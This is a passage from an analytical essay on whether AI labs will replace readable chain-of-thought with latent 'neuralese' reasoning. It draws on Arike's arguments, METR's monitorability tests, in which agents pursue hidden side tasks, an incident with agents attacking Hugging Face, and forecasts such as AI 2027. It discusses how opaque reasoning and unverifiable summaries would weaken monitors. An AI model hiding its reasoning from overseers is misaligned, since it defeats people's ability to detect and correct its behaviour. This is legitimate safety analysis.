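Even a laboratory that cared nothing about long-term risk would lose something useful by giving up visible reasoning. Rauno Arike, who also wrote the essay on Astra's architecture discussed above, collected the main arguments on both sides in *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (2025). He points out that visible reasoning helps laboratories and customers see why a model is ignoring its instructions, and that laboratories use it to build systems that detect misuse. In the discussion below the post, he adds that researchers can use it to find a model's weaknesses and design training to fix them, which he considers one of the stronger reasons to expect written reasoning to last. Another participant cites a user who switched to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its visible reasoning made it easier to write good prompts, even though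 the model didn't seem smarter.

Readable reasoning is also valuable after something goes wrong. Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, said they had relied on it heavily, and Alex Mallen doubted that they could have uncovered half of what they did without it. OpenAI has said that its monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. An AI company that can't explain an incident may find it hard to reassure its customers or prevent a repeat.

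METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) indicates how much reading an agent's reasoning can help a monitor. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had agents try to complete a hidden side task while working on something else. With GPT-5 as the agent, access to its reasoning raised the monitor's catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps partly because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning.

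A large gain may outweigh these benefits. Customers of the leading American laboratories often see only a summary of a model's reasoning, and a model that reasons in vectors could write one too. Its accuracy would be hard to check, but many customers might accept it. A laboratory could also keep an older, readable model for research and sell an opaque one, although what it learned from the first might not apply to the second. A commenter on Arike's post expects every AI company to adopt latent reasoning once it brings meaningfully better capabilities and the immediate problems with the model's behaviour are under control, and Arike agrees.

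A laboratory could wait longer if it doubts that small-scale gains will carry over to larger models. Coconut's advantage over answering directly nearly disappeared in larger models, but the savings in the *SMELT* experiments held up as the models grew. A laboratory can run its own tests at intermediate sizes, and if the gains hold up there, these doubts would no longer be a reason to wait.

### The technical case for and against a transition

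Arike counts a model as neuralese if it can perform more than 10,000 heavy serial operations without passing through text, a limit ten times stricter than Roger's. He gives six arguments for expecting a transition to such models and seven against.

The most basic argument for latent reasoning is that a token carries much less information than a vector. Arike also argues that a model able to reason in both text and vectors could do everything a text-only model can, and switch to hidden computation whenever that was more efficient. Training might favour such a model, since it has more freedom to find a good procedure inside the network than a useful sequence of words. But a model with more capacity doesn't necessarily learn to use it, and the hybrid agents of Zou, Qi and colleagues hardly learned to.

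Recurrence across tokens adds the most compute in initial training, because the model can no longer process a whole text in parallel. It adds less in reinforcement learning, where even an ordinary model has to write its answers one token at a time. Arike wrote that laboratories had until recently spent about 100 times as much compute on initial training as on later training, but that xAI appeared to have spent equal amounts on the two for Grok 4. Tripling the compute for initial training nearly triples the total if that stage accounts for 99% of it, but only doubles the total if it accounts for half. A laboratory could avoid most of the extra compute by adding recurrence after initial training, and that option becomes more attractive as the later stage grows.

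Trends in hardware could push in the same direction. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that frontier models already do useful work while processing tokens with no meaning, so this route to hidden reasoning doesn't require a new architecture. A model's reading speed is usually limited by how fast the chip can calculate, and its writing speed by how fast the chip can move data from memory. Calculation speeds are improving faster than memory speeds, so the time a model needs to think over a block of filler is falling relative to the time it needs to write out its reasoning.

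One argument against a transition, made by Arike, is that natural language is a very good medium for models to think in, because almost all their training data is in it. That data includes many examples of step-by-step reasoning, and no equivalent collection of vectors exists. Models also have to produce essays, emails and code, so one that thought in very different concepts would have to translate them. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) similarly describes language as a strong local optimum, meaning that small changes away from it make a model worse even if something better exists further off. Moving a model past that optimum would probably take a great deal of further training. The Coconut experiments fit this view, since the model learned to reason usefully in vectors only when the researchers started its training with written solutions.

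Reasoning in words may also be more reliable. Arike mentions that separate symbols may be easier to correct than continuous thoughts. Yerram and colleagues later found a similar problem in practice, where small errors built up from one vector to the next.

Depth slows training. A laboratory rarely lets a training run last more than six months, because it wants to use the latest chips and methods. If a deeper model takes twice as long to process each batch of data, only half as many batches fit into that time. The laboratory can make the batches larger, but beyond a certain size this brings rapidly diminishing returns. Deeper models would have to learn considerably more from each example to make up for the slower training.

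Arike's final argument from past experience is that researchers have known for 30 years that recurrent networks are hard to train, and would probably have found an easy solution by now if there were one. A radically new design would also lack the years of engineering that have made transformers efficient, so it might need a large advantage before a laboratory took it seriously. That argument is weaker for looped models now that OpenAI has reportedly used one, but it still holds for recurrence across tokens.

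Arike did not reach a confident conclusion. One commenter thought continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters as it works, might make the debate irrelevant. Such a model could keep the results of its thinking in its parameters without writing them down. Arike replied that the model would still have to reason in text about anything too complex for a single forward pass, wherever it had learned the relevant facts. This seems right for a model that updates slowly, but less so for one that can update many times during a task.

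If a transition is likely anyway, delaying it could make it more abrupt. The post accompanying the paper by Delaney and colleagues warns that if restraint collapses after a few years, laboratories might suddenly apply huge amounts of compute to designs they had avoided, which could cause a dangerous jump in capabilities. But those years would also let researchers study models whose reasoning they can still read, and use them for safety work. The post slightly favours preserving written reasoning. Continued small-scale testing of latent designs would reduce the risk of a sudden jump, but it would also make the designs easier to adopt.

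### Forecasts

Public forecasts of a transition are few and mostly predate Astra. In August 2025, 13 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) gave a median date of June 2027 for the first public release. They put half of the probability between September 2026 and September 2028, and about a tenth after the start of 2030. By November, with 49 forecasters, the estimate had moved to December 2027.

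Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"*, a small prediction market, gave a 70% chance in February 2026 that a leading model with millions of users would be trained this way by the end of 2030. But the market would also count a model whose thinking people can't follow for other reasons, which might include written reasoning that has drifted far enough from ordinary English, so the 70% is not simply a forecast of a new architecture.

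*My AI Predictions for 2027*, by contrast, predicts that language models will still reason in text that year. It also predicts broad agreement that language models are reaching a plateau, but the progress of 2026 makes that look very unlikely. The prediction about written reasoning could still come true, because text-based reasoning has improved so much.

The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which a fictional company called OpenBrain adopts neuralese in March 2027. An explanatory note suggests that real laboratories had not done so because the gain was small compared with the loss of training efficiency. It predicts that new techniques and a larger share of compute for post-training will make the tradeoff much better by April 2027. It also describes other possible outcomes, in which models think in an efficient artificial language or still reason mostly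 in honest English.

After the first report about Astra, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote that events were moving faster than in the scenario. When Pachocki clarified that the increase in depth was small, Larsen called this "great news". The scenario describes a model that passes vectors instead of text from one step to the next, and as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, Astra does not do this.

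In the scenario, OpenBrain's breakthrough comes from thousands of copies of its own AI model working as researchers, not from a smaller developer. In terms of the worked example, the copies both raise the chance of success and lower the development cost. Because they work inside the company, rivals and regulators may not find out about the breakthrough until later.
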